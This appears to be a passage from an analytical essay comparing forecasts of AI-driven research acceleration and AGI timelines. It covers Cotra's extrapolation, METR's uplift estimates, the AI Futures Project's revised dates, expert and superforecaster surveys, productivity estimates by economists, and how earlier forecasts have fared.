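Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12 times, which Cotra considers a surprisingly good match. But she assumes that AI alone doubled the speed of progress, while METR's central figures imply a factor of about 1.7. If half of progress comes from algorithms, using 1.7 instead of 2 lowers the result of the second step from 9 to 6.

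Cotra then argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. To see how the interval could be so short, suppose that the pace doubles each time models improve by a certain amount, and that the first doubling took a year. The second takes six months, because models are improving twice as fast, and the third takes three months. All the doublings after the first take one year in total.

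She cautions that the extrapolation is naive, that her uplift figure is very uncertain, and that she neither worked on METR's assessment nor saw the unredacted report. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), she agreed that the debate urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

The weakest step in the argument for superintelligence within a year is the assumption that acceleration compounds. METR found a faster average pace after October 2025, but this could mean that the pace rose once and then held steady. METR's central figures imply a feedback loop with less than half the strength it needs to sustain itself. Reaching superintelligence within a year would require a much stronger loop, or one that strengthens quickly.

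### Simulating the research process

A simulation uses equations for compute, labour and algorithms, so it can include feedback that a trend line leaves out. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes an early example from 2023. An older model, Biological Anchors, had estimated that companies would have enough compute to train a human-level AI in about 2050, later revised to 2040. Tom Davidson's simulation added the effect of AI on AI research. In it, AI took about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do them all. This forecast covers only what AI is able to do, and employers might take much longer to use it.

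The AI Futures Project's model turns coding ability into a date in three steps:

1. The forecasters choose how good AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. They define this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. They convert that level of ability into effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency.
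3. They simulate the growth of effective compute, including AI's help with research, until it reaches the required amount. The simulation then continues to later milestones.

For the first step, they originally used only METR's time horizon. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, lowered the 80% time horizon he requires from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

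The shape of the trend matters even more. Going from Mythos Preview's 4 hours in April 2026 to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about nine doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI reaches 2,000 hours in spring 2029. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, that happens about a year earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that people strongly disagree about how much the trend should bend upwards, and add that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

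They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and estimate how often the remainder doubles. If engineers' uplift is 2.5 today and an Automated Coder requires 25, the remainder must grow from 1.5 to 24, which takes four doublings. If today's uplift is instead 4, it takes three. The method avoids some problems with time horizons, but it depends on disputed estimates of uplift. The project has also added a version based on AI companies' revenue.

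The forecasts have moved a great deal:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 (Kokotajlo), about 2030 (Eli Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 (all the project's forecasters) |

A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder. It is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* also quotes the project's forecast of a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

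METR's report was the largest reason for the change in November. The forecasters calculated that, if METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They had expected far less acceleration. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group had become less optimistic about speed-ups before full automation. METR's evidence was about those speed-ups, so a large revision was reasonable.

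One heavily redacted report about one company is weak evidence for a forecast date. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Zvi's forecast moved in the same direction as the project's, but he still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%.

### Asking experts

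Experts can take account of evidence that no model includes, but survey results depend on the choice of respondents and the wording of the questions. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute. The respondents were 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, while the median superforecaster gave 8%.

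The event would occur if effective compute grew by as large a factor in any two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. Buying more chips could contribute, though both groups thought growth in physical compute was unlikely to accelerate significantly.

METR also asked how the forecasts would change under certain conditions. If AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the median forecasts would be 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. The gap between the two groups would nearly close, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their forecasts.

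The groups disagreed much more about the effects on society. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. Many superforecasters thought that physical barriers and human intervention would prevent such effects even if research accelerated. The sample was tiny, and METR warns that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

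*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a larger, ongoing survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts for AGI, which would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

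Asking people to predict a panel's later judgement can cause confusion, because a forecast that 30% of panellists will choose a scenario is different from a forecast that the scenario has a 30% chance of happening. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute misreported answers to one such question and then corrected its report.

Experts may also rely on the same published projections. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 92 gigawatts of large data centres worldwide by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The International Energy Agency had already projected 62 to 108 gigawatts. If the experts used that projection, their agreement with it adds little evidence that it is right.

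Some of the best-informed forecasters work at AI companies, though they also have a commercial interest in the answer. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. He based this on public evidence, including the best score on a test of reproducing published research, which rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

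Clark argues that AI research is mostly methodical engineering, which AI already does well. He accepts that AI cannot yet produce radically new ideas, but thinks it could still improve itself without them, though more slowly. In another of his examples, AI still trails people at fine-tuning small models. The best AI systems scored 25% to 28%, while versions tuned by people scored 51%.

Clark's 60% does not contradict the 20% in METR's pilot, because Clark is forecasting whether a system will be able to build its successor, while the pilot's participants were forecasting how fast progress would be. A system with that ability could still work no faster than people do, or a laboratory could choose not to use it.

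### Forecasts of productivity

Past technologies are more useful for forecasting how fast institutions will adopt AI than how fast AI will speed up research. A forecast based on electricity and computers puts a clear rise in national productivity between 2037 and 2067. That range depends on which technologies the forecaster includes and when each began, and it will not hold if AI removes the obstacles that slowed the earlier ones.

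Economists can instead add up AI's effects on individual tasks. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He started with the share of work exposed to AI, about 20%, and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of it within the decade, or 4.6% of all work. He expected costs for that work to fall by about 14%.

Critics disputed the numbers Acemoglu used, though not the method of multiplying them. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other estimates into the same framework and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Critics also objected that Acemoglu left out new products and faster science. Economists at Goldman Sachs had forecast in 2023 that AI could add about 1.5 points a year for a decade, beginning only once firms had widely adopted it.

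The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted a gain in sales per employee within three years that was more than twice Acemoglu's ten-year estimate for total factor productivity. Their prediction does not refute his estimate, because sales per employee can rise for reasons that total factor productivity excludes, such as extra equipment. The gains they have seen so far are still below his estimate.

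### How the forecasts have fared

A forecaster can be right about what AI can do but wrong about how people use it. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* forecasts both. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged the essay remarkably accurate but listed three errors, which are in the table with later forecasts.

| Forecast | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people at the game Diplomacy in 2025 (Kokotajlo, 2021) | Capability | Too late, as it happened in 2022 |
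| The US restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 (Kokotajlo, 2021) | Government action | Too late, as it happened in 2022 |
| AI-generated propaganda rises (Kokotajlo, 2021) | Use of AI | Too high, as of April 2025 |
| AI use grows by over a quarter in six months (US firms, 2023) | Adoption | Too high, as it grew by 14% |
| 22% of firms use AI within six months (US firms, winter 2025–26) | Adoption | About right, at 21.1% |
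| AI speeds up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 (Ryan Greenblatt) | Research speed | Probably too low |

The essay on *AI 2027* is not a neutral assessment, because its author helped write that scenario. But the errors were in both directions. Capability and government action came sooner than Kokotajlo expected, while the social effect he predicted had not appeared.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described gradually improving agents in 2025 and 2026, an intelligence explosion in 2027 and superintelligence by early 2028. Its main predictions are not yet due. In August 2026, its authors judged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress had run at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which would put it about two to five months behind after 16 months. Their November finding that acceleration was five months ahead is compatible with this because it covered only one quantity at one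 company.

The authors revised their dates in both directions as new evidence came in. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows that three of the authors moved towards later dates during 2025 and two moved back towards earlier ones in early 2026. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but shifts of several years within months suggest that all these dates needed wide margins of error.

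Benchmark forecasts have often been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues also found that AI's coding ability grew faster in early 2026 than they had expected, although they were already among the forecasters who expected the fastest progress.

Accurate benchmark forecasts do not show who is right about the longer term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups could predict similar scores on the next test and still disagree about whether high scores would soon lead to much greater effects on research or the economy.

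Some expectations for agents have been too high. In an October 2025 interview quoted in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), Andrej Karpathy complained of "over-prediction" in the industry and thought agents would need about a decade of work. Coding agents became far more useful and popular within the next six months, which counts against his timetable for coding. But the companies' own records still show frequent failures on tasks of a few hours, so he was right that agents were hard to make reliable. Neither result measures how many firms have reorganised their work around agents.

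METR's finding in November surprised even specialists. Zvi reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had forecast 1.15 to 1.3, well below METR's central figure of about 1.7 for AI's contribution, though METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3. Kokotajlo had put the chance of trends speeding up as much as they did at about 4%. Zvi argues that the forecasters should have paid more attention to what the companies were already reporting. In September, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Outsiders had good reasons to doubt such claims, but here their doubts made their forecasts too low.

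Some forecasts can no longer be graded. Clark reports that Cotra thought AI might handle tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026, but METR's tests cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

### Facts, definitions and conditions

The table shows four combinations of research and uptake, with people who expect or worry about each.

| | Slow uptake | Fast uptake |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast research** | Laboratories move far ahead of other institutions (Cotra's worry; compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor) | New capabilities soon change the whole economy (AI Futures Project) |
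| **Slow research** | Models improve gradually and firms gain little for years (close to Acemoglu's 2024 estimate) | Firms reorganise around models that are improving slowly, and productivity rises anyway |

The disagreements over how fast AI will speed up AI research and how fast institutions will absorb new capabilities are both about facts. Measurements inside AI laboratories could settle much of the first, but the second needs evidence from outside the labs, such as redesigned work and rising output.

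The top-left combination is easy to mistake for a slow world. *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan* describes Cotra's worry that companies will concentrate on AI research and neglect products such as personal assistants until much better models make them easy to build. Uptake would then look slow until shortly before it became fast. Narayanan agreed that seeing AI companies let AI systems lead teams, handle procurement and move significant sums of money would substantially change his views.

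The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they define their milestones differently. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to replace only AI researchers, while the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But the AI Futures Project also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That milestone is fairly similar to the institute's AGI, yet the forecasts for the two are still about two decades apart. Most of this gap therefore reflects a disagreement about facts, although the institute surveyed its panel before METR published its findings.

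The term AGI causes more trouble when it is left undefined. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI suggests in TechCentral.ie that the term may become less relevant as AI systems grow more versatile. Writers can still make claims about AGI testable. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* lists abilities that Anthropic's prediction implies, such as automating the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely. It treats the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously has none of these abilities by the start of July 2027. This tests ability, so AI could pass even if employers had automated very few jobs.

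Other forecasts are conditional, and they go untested if their stated conditions aren't met. Cotra's year applies only if acceleration compounds, the panel's 2050 only if AGI arrives before 2100, and Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points only if AI is widely adopted.

The AI Futures Project's forecast is conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. That condition may already have failed, because Anthropic has postponed its next model by at least six weeks. A six-week delay could explain the forecast's error if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in February 2028, but it would explain very little of the error if none had arrived by 2030.
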